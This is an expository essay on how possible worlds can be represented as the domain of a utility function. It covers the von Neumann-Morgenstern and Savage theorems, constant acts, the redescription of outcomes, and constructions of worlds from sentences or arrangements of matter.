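# Formal domains for utility functions: how possible worlds are represented so that they can be evaluated

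## What does a utility function need before it can be applied to whole worlds?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might get, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In most applications, the outcomes are limited in scope, such as a sum of money, a meal, or the result of an operation. Some questions require a function that ranks possible worlds instead. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including the whole past and future.

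A utility function needs a domain, the set of objects to which it assigns values. Sums of money are already numbers, so they can serve as the domain directly. Possible worlds must first be represented by mathematical objects, such as numbers or strings, and the choice of representation affects which preferences an agent can express and which gambles it can evaluate. Ordinary utility theory mostly leaves this choice to whoever applies it.

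### Three holidays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller choosing among holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. She then has a preference ordering, which is a relation "at least as good as" that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means, for example, that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.

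A function u represents the ordering when u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly if B is at least as good as A. Every complete and transitive ordering on a finite set has such a representation. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, suggests the name "fundamental theorem of utility" for results that establish which preferences have such a representation.

The numbers 0, 1, 2 fit the traveller's ordering, but so do 0, 1, 1000. Because the ordering allows such different numbers, their averages are useless for comparing gambles. For example, a fair coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

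To get numbers that one can sensibly average, decision theorists look at preferences between gambles. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities, adding up to one, to outcomes. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to sit at 3/4, because 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. That weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility. In general, a lottery that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on up to xₙ with probability pₙ, has expected utility

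p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the example has simply assumed that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preference. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* gives a full proof, with the axioms in a form due to N. E. Jensen (1967). The preferences range over lotteries, and a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. Such a compound lottery reduces to a simple one by ordinary arithmetic: an even chance of playing p or q, where p yields some prize with probability 0.2 and q yields it with probability 0.6, yields that prize with probability 0.4. The axioms are these:

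- Completeness: for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- The Archimedean axiom: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q. (A mixture here gives both lotteries a positive probability.)
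- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with any third lottery r is at least as good as the mixture of q with r in the same proportions, so long as p and q have some positive weight in it.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so any other function v that meets the condition has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Multiplying the traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest.

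The proof generalises the method used in the holiday example. If lottery s is better than lottery r, the axioms imply that for any lottery p between them there is exactly one weight α for which the agent is indifferent between p and the mixture αs + (1 − α)r. The proof defines the utility of p as that weight. Independence then implies that the utility of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions. For lotteries better than s or worse than r, the proof repeats the construction on a wider interval and rescales the utilities so that those already assigned stay the same.

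People have disputed each axiom. Many say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars, which conflicts with the Archimedean axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Two limits of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem matter more for whole worlds. The first is that it covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes each, even if the full set of outcomes is infinite. When a lottery can have infinitely many possible outcomes, the axioms no longer guarantee that an agent maximizes expected utility. The online essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs an agent that satisfies the axioms but does not maximize expected utility.

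The other limit is that the theorem takes the set of outcomes as given. *VNM Theorem*, abramdemski's summary of the result, starts from "some set of outcomes" and builds gambles on top of it, which is standard. The axioms don't determine what the outcomes are or how finely to divide them, and they don't restrict u. If we assign any numbers to the outcomes and rank lotteries by expected utility, the resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms. Any reason to reject some utility functions on possible worlds therefore has to come from outside the axioms.

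### From labels to worlds

The label "Cardiff" covers an enormous number of ways the world could be, because it doesn't specify the weather, the price of the hotel, who wins the next election or what happens to the city in a thousand years. If a traveller cares only about which city she visits, none of this matters and a domain of three labels is enough.

Suppose she likes Cardiff because her brother lives there, and the earlier numbers applied when she assumed he would be at home. Cardiff is worth 1 with him there and 0.2 without him. If she learns there is an even chance that he will be away at sea, the expected utility of a trip to Cardiff falls to 0.6, below Bangkok's 3/4. The value of "Cardiff" has changed even though her tastes have not, because the label stood for a lottery over two more specific outcomes. The solution is to put those outcomes in the domain.

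As a rough test, an outcome is described in enough detail if no further fact the agent might learn about it would change its utility. A page or two may be enough for the traveller. An agent that cares about strangers, or about what happens after its own death, needs a much longer description, and if its concerns have no limit in space or time, each outcome must be a whole world.

The online essay *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* starts from the observation that an agent has only finite information about its universe, so it must allow for a very large variety of possible realities and be able to evaluate its utility function on each of them. The essay adds that it is not obvious what sort of mathematical object the function's domain should contain.

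The way one describes outcomes can even decide whether an agent counts as irrational. The economist Maurice Allais published a well-known case in 1953. In one version a hundred numbered tickets go into a draw, and the agent faces two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, option L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
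| Second choice, option L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, option L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and also L₃ to L₄. Within each choice, both options have the same last column, so by Independence that column should make no difference. Without that column, the two choices are identical. No utility function on sums of money fits both preferences.

But suppose that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than merely ending up with nothing. If plain nothing has value 0, $2,400 has value 1, $2,500 has value 1.05, and nothing with regret has value −1, then the expected utility of L₁ is 0.9965 and that of L₂ is 1, while L₃ has 0.3465 and L₄ has 0.34. Preferring L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄ now maximises expected utility. The philosopher John Broome defends a similar response to apparent failures of transitivity, arguing that if the context of a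 choice affects how the agent perceives an option, the option's description should reflect it.

If outcomes can be split at will, almost any behaviour can be made to fit the axioms. Possible worlds seem a natural place to stop splitting, since a complete description has no details left to add, but they make Completeness harder to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and two whole worlds may differ in millions of such respects. A common answer, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent may have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without violating the other requirements.

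Some theorists, most prominently the statistician Leonard Savage, would not apply utility theory to whole worlds. Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", and complains that modern Bayesians do so anyway. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* is also cautious, treating von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as defined only relative to a given context of possible outcomes. It suggests that, in a bigger context, indifference between two outcomes may only mean that the agent would not sacrifice any probability of something more important to get one rather than the other. Enlarging the domain might therefore change what the utility numbers mean.

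### Four choices that a small example hides

To define a utility function on worlds, one has to choose a set of objects, a topology on that set, a collection of events that receive probabilities, and the conditions the function must meet. If the objects are just three holidays, the last three choices hardly arise. But they are separate choices, and Fishburn treats the corresponding problems separately. He covers countable sets in one chapter and uncountable sets, along with continuous utilities, in the next, and he covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes well before general probability measures.

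The objects in a utility function's domain determine which differences between worlds can affect the utility it assigns. If two worlds are represented by the same object, they get the same number, even if the agent prefers one to the other.

A topology adds a notion of closeness to a set. It is a collection of subsets, called open sets, that includes the empty set, the whole set, every union of its members, and every intersection of finitely many of them. A sequence converges to a point x if every open set that contains x also contains all but finitely many terms of the sequence. Whether a sequence converges therefore depends on the topology. On the real numbers, the usual open sets are the unions of intervals without their endpoints. With these open sets, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … converges to 0, because every such interval around 0, however short, contains all the terms from some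 stage on. In the discrete topology, every set of numbers is open. The sequence then does not converge to 0, because the set that contains only 0 is open and contains no term of the sequence.

Continuity depends on the topology in the same way, so requiring utility to be continuous has no content until someone has chosen a topology. A real-valued function is continuous if, for every open set of values, the objects that the function sends into that set form an open set. Along any convergent sequence, the values of a continuous function therefore converge to its value at the limit. Under the usual topology, the function that equals 1 for every number above zero and 0 for every other number is not continuous, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … converges to 0, and the function equals 1 at every term but 0 at the limit. Under the discrete topology, every function is continuous, including this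 one.

Lotteries can have a topology even when their outcomes have no interesting one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat lotteries over finitely many outcomes as points in ordinary space with the usual distance. If the outcomes are holidays in three cities, the lotteries form a triangle with a city at each corner, and expected utility varies continuously across the triangle whatever utility each city has.

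Events are the sets to which a probability measure assigns probabilities. They must include the whole set, the complement of each event, and the union of any countable list of events. A real-valued function is measurable if, for every number c, the objects with value above c form an event. Suppose a gambler knows only that a die, which may be loaded, shows an odd number with probability 1/2. The events are then "odd", "even", the whole set and the empty set. A prize of 1 for odd and 0 for even is measurable and has an expected value of 1/2. A prize equal to the number on the die is not measurable, because {4, 5, 6}, the set where it exceeds 3, is not an event. Its expected value is not fixed either, because what the gambler knows is compatible with a die that shows only 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5, and with one that shows only 5 or 6, for an average of 5.5.

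The conditions on the utility function come last because most of them depend on the other choices. One might require the function to be continuous, measurable, bounded (confined between two fixed numbers), or computable by a program.

### A button pressed or not pressed each day

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives a simple example in which these choices matter. An agent lives in a universe that contains only a button. Each day it either presses the button, recorded as 1, or leaves it alone, recorded as 0. A history is the infinite string of these digits, one for each day. Since the universe contains nothing else, a whole history is a possible world. The agent wants the button pressed at least once and does not care when. From this seemingly harmless aim, the essay develops a paradox about putting things off.

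At least three domains could be used for this agent. The smallest contains only the two possible states of a single day, 0 and 1. A function on this domain can rank a day with a press above a day without one, but it cannot express what the agent wants, even if we add up the daily scores. Suppose there are only two days. The agent regards 01 and 11 as equally good, since each contains a press. If the value of a history were a sum of daily scores, a press on the first day would therefore add nothing, and 10 would be no better than 00. But the agent thinks 10 is better. Fishburn devotes several chapters to the special conditions under which the utility of a whole is a sum over its parts, such as periods of time, and this agent's preferences do not meet them.

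A second domain consists of finite histories of some fixed length. There are eight three-day histories, from 000 to 111, and the function can assign 0 to 000 and 1 to the other seven. This is the right function if the universe ends after the third day. If the universe continues, 000 has the same problem as "Cardiff". It covers histories in which the agent presses the button on the fourth day as well as the one in which it never does, so its value depends on how probable these histories are. With thousand-day histories, the string of a thousand zeros has the same problem.

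The third domain is the set of whole histories. It is infinite, and no numbered list, even an infinite one, could contain all its members. The agent's aim is easy to state exactly on this domain. The utility function assigns 0 to the history 000…, in which the button is never pressed, and 1 to every other history.

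## Should the states an agent is unsure of be kept apart from the outcomes it values?

In the button universe, the agent is unsure which whole history is the actual one, and it also cares which one is. Leonard Savage put the states an agent is unsure of and the consequences it values in two separate sets. This separation yields a powerful theorem, but it works poorly when outcomes are as detailed as possible worlds.

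### Savage's framework

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954) introduces the framework with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook has three options for a sixth egg, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
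| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and can involve money, health, the well-being of others or the will of God. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. If a cook doesn't know whether an egg is rotten or whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet, the decision table needs four states, one for each combination of answers to those two questions.

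The agent's preferences rank acts, and Savage imposes seven postulates on them. P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. P2 is his formal version of the sure-thing principle, which he illustrates with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. More exactly, suppose two acts have the same consequences outside some event B, where an event is a set of states. P2 requires that if we replace those shared consequences with others, in the same way for both acts, the agent's preference between the acts stays the same.

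Allais's ticket draw has this structure, with tickets as states. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, note that a table of this kind turns Allais's lotteries into Savage's acts. So the popular choices in the table strictly speaking violate P2, a different condition from Independence.

The other postulates are:

- P3: learning that an event has occurred never changes how the agent ranks consequences, unless the agent considers the event virtually impossible.
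- P4: which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that giving either act any other consequence on one of them leaves the preference intact.
- P7: if an act is at least as good as each consequence of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act, and likewise with "at most". This matters for acts with infinitely many consequences.

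Preferences that satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates determine a unique probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, unique up to positive affine transformation. The agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Savage derives the probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in their lotteries as given.

He does this with bets. If the agent would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B, the agent considers A more probable. He gets numbers by dividing the states into many events of nearly equal probability, such as the possible results of a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses give 1,024 such events. If A is at least as probable as 716 of them together but less probable than 717, its probability is about 0.7, and more tosses can make the figure as precise as one likes. The method needs infinitely many states.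 Gaifman and Liu (2018) observe in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that with just the two states of the omelet problem, preferences constrain the probabilities and utilities but don't fix them.

### The problem of constant acts

Savage's agent has preferences between acts, but the theorem assigns utilities to consequences. Savage connects the two through constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One consequence is better than another if the agent prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. Every consequence therefore needs a constant act, and Savage's framework includes all of them because it counts every function from states to consequences as an act.

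Suppose there are two states, rain and no rain, and three consequences: a walk in the rain, a walk under a clear sky, and an afternoon at home. There are nine functions from the states to the consequences.

| | If it rains | If it does not rain | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet walk | wet walk | no |
| 2 | wet walk | dry walk | yes: walk in any weather |
| 3 | wet walk | home | yes: walk only in rain |
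| 4 | dry walk | wet walk | no |
| 5 | dry walk | dry walk | no |
| 6 | dry walk | home | no |
| 7 | home | wet walk | no |
| 8 | home | dry walk | yes: walk only if it is dry |
| 9 | home | home | yes: stay at home |

Five of the nine are impossible, because they put a clear sky in the rainy state or rain in the dry one. They include two of the three constant acts, 1 and 5. If the afternoon at home is also split into two versions, one with rain on the windows and one without, there are four consequences and sixteen functions. Only four of these functions are possible, and none of those is constant. A possible world includes the weather along with everything else, so if consequences are whole worlds and there are at least two states, no constant act is possible.

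The philosopher John Broome calls the requirement that preferences cover every combination of states and consequences the rectangular field assumption. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who plans to fly to a nearby city and finds the flight cancelled. "Arrived by plane" is not a possible consequence in that state, yet Savage's theory requires an act that yields it there. In the omelet problem, the theory requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu list the philosopher James Joyce among several people who have noticed this problem with constant acts. They add that Fishburn had already considered the extreme case, in which two states have no possible consequences in common.

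P3 makes it hard to avoid the problem by describing consequences more vaguely. Savage imagines someone who must choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket were consequences, her preferences would violate P3. Savage therefore treats the purchases as acts, whose consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim. A consequence has to be detailed enough that its value no longer depends on the state, but each added detail may make it impossible in more states.

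A defender can reply that constant acts only have to be imaginable. Savage thinks that people who use the theory to check their own decisions for consistency need only ask what they would do in a given situation. Perhaps they can also ask what they would do if offered a miracle. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine the miraculous omelet, but object that he must also rank it alongside real possibilities and give it a utility. The reply has some force for omelets, since most people can say how much they would enjoy one however it came about. But it fails for whole worlds, because the constant act would have to produce a world without rain in a state in which it rains, which is a contradiction.

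Gaifman and Liu's own solution is to require only two constant acts, which they prove are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them. The consequences of these acts are given utilities 0 and 1, and bets between them yield the probabilities as before. To find the utility of arriving by plane, suppose that the flight departs with probability 0.8. The traveller considers a gamble that gives her the arrival if the flight departs and the consequence with utility 0 otherwise, so she never has to think about arriving on a cancelled flight. She compares it with gambles that give the consequence with utility 1 in only some of the cases where the flight departs, and the consequence with utility 0 otherwise. If she is indifferent when those cases have a total probability of 0.6, arriving by plane has utility 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

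The result covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which Gaifman and Liu think are all that a realistic theory needs. They also drop Savage's assumption that every countable union of events is an event, and construct models of his first six postulates with only countably many states. But even two constant acts may be too many to assume, since the table above allows only one, and there are none when the consequences are whole worlds.

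### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage uses "world" for whatever object the person is concerned about. His examples range from a single egg to the "exact and entire past, present, and future history of the universe". A smaller world leaves out distinctions that a larger one includes. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state if the world is the one brown egg in a dozen, but it corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states if the world is the whole dozen. Savage says that using the larger world does no harm in principle. He is still reluctant to adopt the history of the universe as the world once and for all, because he finds the idea vague and suspects that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality.

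Binmore quotes Savage's word "preposterous" in support of confining the theory to small worlds, but Savage uses it more narrowly, to describe the proverb "Look before you leap" taken to its extreme. The proverb would then require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail, in the light of every possible state. Savage calls this ridiculous because no human being could come close to doing it, and he adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. *Making decisions in large worlds* similarly describes a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. These human limits are a good reason for people to work with small worlds, but they do not show that the postulates would be wrong for an agent without such limits.

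Savage was more worried about whether a small world gives the right answers. His example is Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. In the small world, these are three sure consequences. In the grand world, the convertible is itself an act with uncertain results, because its value depends on things like whether Jones gets his holiday in a warm place or someone in his family falls ill. Savage defines preferences in the small world so that they agree with those in the grand world. He asks whether one can also calculate these preferences within the small world, from one fixed utility for each prize and one probability for each small-world state.

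If the full theory holds in the grand world, P1 and P2 also hold in the small world, as does P7 when there are finitely many prizes. P3 can fail, as it does in the example of the bathing suit and the racket, and P4, P5 and P6 are not guaranteed either.

Even if all seven postulates hold, the derived probabilities can misrepresent what the agent believes. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet summer equally likely. A convertible is worth 6 to him in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, and no car is worth 0. A ticket that gives him the convertible if the summer is dry has an expected utility of 1/2 · 6 = 3, and one that gives him the convertible if the summer is wet has 1/2 · 2 = 1. Someone who treats the convertible as a fixed prize, with its average utility of 4, can explain these values only by giving a dry summer probability 3/4, since 3/4 · 4 = 3 and 1/4 · 4 = 1. These probabilities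 correctly predict all of Jones's choices between such tickets, but they don't match his beliefs. This example has too few states to satisfy P6, but Savage constructs an infinite one with the same defect.

He calls a small world with the right probabilities a microcosm, and one that satisfies the postulates but may have the wrong ones a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities are right if, for any two prizes f and g and any small-world event B of positive probability,

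E(f − g | B) = E(f − g),

where E stands for expected utility in the grand world. In words, learning that B has occurred must not change the expected difference in value between the prizes. Numbers drawn from a lottery drum normally meet this condition, because they affect nothing in a person's life except the prizes. Summer weather and convertibles do not. Savage admits that he cannot check the condition in general without taking the grand world "much too seriously". A coarse domain can thus support the right choices even when the probabilities and utilities derived from it are not the agent's own.

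### When do two outcomes count as different?

The natural remedy is to describe outcomes more finely, but someone then has to decide how finely. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No fixed ranking of slices explains both choices. They violate the contraction property, according to which an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it.

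The guest avoids the largest slice only out of politeness, so we can redescribe her options as "the medium slice, with a larger one left for others" and "the medium slice, with only a smaller one left". These are now different outcomes, so neither set of options contains the other and the contraction property no longer applies to her choices. Baccelli and Mongin object that this defence of the property is logically trivial, because it works only by leaving no choices that could violate the property.

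Broome's rule, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is meant to stop people from defending every choice by redescribing its outcomes. Two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The rule allows the guest's redescription, because it is rational to care about manners. But suppose another guest's choices depended on which hand the host used to hold the plate. If that difference gives no one a reason to prefer either outcome, the outcomes count as the same and the choices break the axiom.

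The rule gives the axioms some content again, but one must know which preferences are rational before applying them, and people often turn to the axioms to find that out. Anyone who thinks that no preference between two distinct things is irrational in itself must also treat every difference as making two outcomes distinct, so the axioms again exclude nothing.

Baccelli and Mongin don't think that rules of this kind cure the defects of redescription. They would test each proposal by developing it formally within decision theory. Sen's cases pass this test, though still only trivially. For Allais's case, they find that a theory of regret or disappointment either keeps the threatened axiom or reproduces Allais's pattern of choices, but not both. Others are friendlier to redescription. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report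 that Richard Bradley largely endorses it in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. One constraint might limit how much worse regret can make an outcome. Constraining the utility function seems the most promising answer to the charge of emptiness, since a theory with finely described outcomes can then still conflict with what people choose.

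Finer outcomes also make the rectangular field assumption less plausible. Suppose "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" and "nothing, without having turned anything down" are separate consequences. Savage's theory then requires an act that yields the first on some tickets and the second on others, but no one can both turn down the money and not turn it down in a single choice.

### One set for states and consequences

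If consequences have to be this detailed, we might stop distinguishing them from states. Let W be the set of possible worlds, and let an act be a function f from W to W. With finitely many worlds, the expected utility of f is the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) · u(f(w)). Here P(w) is the probability that w is the starting point, and u(f(w)) is the utility of the world that the act leads to. The utility function then has a single domain, W.

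If worlds differ only in whether it rains and whether the agent presses a button, there are four worlds and 4⁴ = 256 functions from the set of worlds to itself. If the agent cannot change the weather, each world can lead only to the two worlds with the same weather, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions. None of these 16 is constant. Pressing the button is the function that sends each world to the world with the same weather and a button press.

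Impossible constant acts are now easy to identify, but Savage's derivation still needs them. A new difficulty is that a complete world already includes what the agent does. If the agent presses, then a world w in which it doesn't press was never the actual world, and it is unclear what being "in" w could mean. One can read w as the history that would have happened by default, or one can group together worlds that differ only in the agent's choice and its effects. These groups are Savage's states. For an agent that acts, it therefore seems hard to avoid separating what it is unsure of from what it brings about, though every utility can still be assigned to worlds.

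The idea of valuing worlds directly is older than Savage's theory. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered gambles of the form "α if p is true, β if it is false". Gaifman and Liu explain that α and β are worlds, or classes of equally good worlds, though they at first look like ordinary payoffs. This lets Ramsey avoid Savage's kind of constant acts, as does Richard Jeffrey, who attaches value to propositions.

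### Continuous acts only

Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, keep Savage's separate sets of states and outcomes but allow fewer acts. In their examples, a doctor chooses a drug, a firm chooses a factory design, and a panel chooses a climate policy. The drug's effect is a continuous function of the patient's blood chemistry and blood pressure, the factory's profit of market prices, and the policy's effect of atmospheric and economic conditions. No available drug makes the patient's health jump at an exact level of cholesterol, but Savage's theory requires the doctor to have preferences over acts with such jumps, because it allows her to follow one act on an event and any other act outside it.

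Pivato and Vergopoulos therefore give both states and outcomes a topology and admit only continuous, bounded acts. They also restrict the events, because instruments are imprecise. Suppose the doctor's measurements place one type of cholesterol between 7.45 and 8.55 milligrams per decilitre and another between 10.2 and 11.8. The right prescription depends on whether the total is below 20. Her measurements allow any total from 17.65 to 20.35, and she has no instrument that measures the total directly, so she cannot tell which prescription is right.

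The events that receive probabilities are regular open sets. An open set is regular if adding its boundary points and then taking the largest open set inside the result gives back the original set. On the real line, the interval (0, 1), which excludes its endpoints, is regular. The union of (0, 1) and (1, 2) is not, because the procedure fills in the missing point 1 and produces (0, 2). Pivato and Vergopoulos therefore replace the union of two events with their join, which is the union with such gaps filled. If the states are the numbers between 0 and 2 and probability is proportional to length, (0, 1) and (1, 2) have probability 1/2 each, and their join has probability 1. The state being exactly 1 is not an event, which suits an agent whose instruments could never determine whether the state is exactly 1.

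Savage defined preferences given an event by splicing acts together. Splices are usually discontinuous, so Pivato and Vergopoulos start with a separate preference ordering for each observable event. They also need a set of acts rich enough that an act's behaviour on one event does not limit how good it can be on a neighbouring one. The set of all differentiable functions can meet this condition, but the set of polynomials cannot, because a polynomial's values on any short interval determine it everywhere.

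Their axioms include a version of the sure-thing principle for observable events, and a condition that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Another axiom requires that if the step from outcome x to outcome y is worth at least as much as the step from v to w when the agent trades them off on one event, it is not worth less on another. If the outcome space is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two separate non-empty open parts, the preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility. The utility function is continuous and unique up to positive affine transformation, and, unlike Savage's, it need not be bounded. The probabilities are unique, and every non-empty observable event has positive probability.

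This removes the artificial jumps but keeps the constant acts, which are all continuous and which Pivato and Vergopoulos include as riskless alternatives. If the outcomes are levels of health, the theorem requires, for each level, an act that gives the patient that level whatever the state of their blood, and no drug does that. The theorem also requires the outcome space to be connected, which rules out a list of three holidays with the discrete topology.

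Under further assumptions about the spaces and events, a second theorem replaces the original states with new ones built from the observable events. Each new state is a consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to all of these events, and Pivato and Vergopoulos interpret it as a complete description of the world as the agent perceives it. These assignments form the Stone space of the events, which carries a countably additive probability measure.

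## What mathematical object can stand for a possible world?

Pivato and Vergopoulos construct states as assignments of "true" and "false" to events, and some philosophers have constructed whole possible worlds in much the same way. Others have constructed worlds from points of space-time or from propositions. David Lewis held that possible worlds exist as concretely as our own universe, so they don't need to be constructed.

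We can define a utility function on any of these objects if worlds that the agent values differently get different objects. In the button universe, for example, we could replace each history with the number of the first day on which the agent presses the button, or with 0 if it never does. The histories 0110… and 0101… both become 2. These numbers are enough for an agent that only wants the button pressed at least once, but not for one that wants it pressed on the third day. An encoding lets us recover each world from its object, so we can turn every utility function on worlds into one on the objects.

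### Worlds as sets of sentences

Rudolf Carnap introduced state-descriptions in 1947. *Reducing Possible Worlds to Language* (Bricker 1987) defines a state-description as a set that contains, for each atomic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation, and nothing else. An atomic sentence applies a predicate to named things. If the only names are "Adam" and "Bob" and the only predicates are "is tall" and "is married", there are four atomic sentences and 2⁴ = 16 state-descriptions.

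To find out if Adam is tall, we check whether the set contains "Adam is tall" or its negation. Other facts follow from the atomic ones. For example, "Everyone is married" is true if the set contains both "Adam is married" and "Bob is married". For the button universe, we can give each day a name and use the single predicate "is a day with a press". Each state-description then specifies whether the button is pressed on each day, so it contains the same information as an infinite binary history.

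Carnap's method needs a carefully chosen language. Adding the predicate "is a bachelor" raises the number of state-descriptions to 64, and 28 of them describe at least one married bachelor. Bricker also objects that only things with names exist in these worlds. With two names, no state-description includes a third person, so an agent cannot express a preference for a world with more people.

Richard Jeffrey's "novels" remove this second limit. A novel is a maximal consistent set of sentences. For every sentence of the language, atomic or not, it contains either that sentence or its negation, and all its sentences could be true together. A sentence is true in a world if it occurs in that world's novel. A novel can therefore contain "someone exists who is neither Adam nor Bob", even if the language has no name for that person. Bricker points out that "consistent" has to mean more than free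 of logical contradiction, since logic alone does not rule out married bachelors.

### Worlds as arrangements

W. V. Quine described worlds with numbers instead of sentences, in a construction associated with *Propositional Objects* (1968). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* explains the construction for a Newtonian space-time. Every point gets three coordinates for its place and one for its time. We then assign 1 to each point that contains matter and 0 to each empty point. To check for matter at place (2, 0, 5) at time 7, we look up the digit for (2, 0, 5, 7). Larger facts, such as whether a cat is on a mat, have to follow from the whole arrangement of 1s and 0s.

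Moving the origin of the coordinate system changes the coordinates of matter but not its arrangement. Quine's construction therefore treats assignments that differ only in their coordinate system as one world. For example, on a line, matter at positions 0 and 3 is the same arrangement as matter at positions 5 and 8.

One has to decide which changes of coordinates leave a world the same. When Bricker compares the shapes of pieces of matter, he treats mirror images as the same. On that standard, a universe that contains only a left-handed glove is the same world as one that contains only a right-handed glove. An agent that prefers one glove to the other needs a stricter standard that distinguishes mirror images.

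Some preferences depend on which individual the agent is, and a possible world alone cannot represent them. Suppose a patient with amnesia knows that the hospital will send one of its two amnesiac patients home tomorrow and operate on the other. She may know every fact about the world as a whole and still not know which patient she is. She hopes to be the one who goes home, but the world is the same in either case, so a utility function on worlds gives both cases the same number. Quine's "centered worlds" solve this problem. *Worlds and Propositions* (Bricker 1983) describes a centered world as in effect a pair of a world and an individual, and says that belief and desire need objects of roughly this kind. For an agent that cares only about how the world goes, the world is enough.

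Quine's construction is a form of combinatorialism, an approach that builds worlds by recombining basic elements. The elements might be particles and their properties, in which case a fact about a world would be a fact about which particles have which properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that if all the elements come from our world, no combination contains more matter than our world does. A combinatorialist can use numbers to represent extra particles, but the choice of numbers is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why one such choice should determine what is possible. This arbitrariness doesn't matter for a utility function, because each world keeps its utility when we replace one set of numbers with another.

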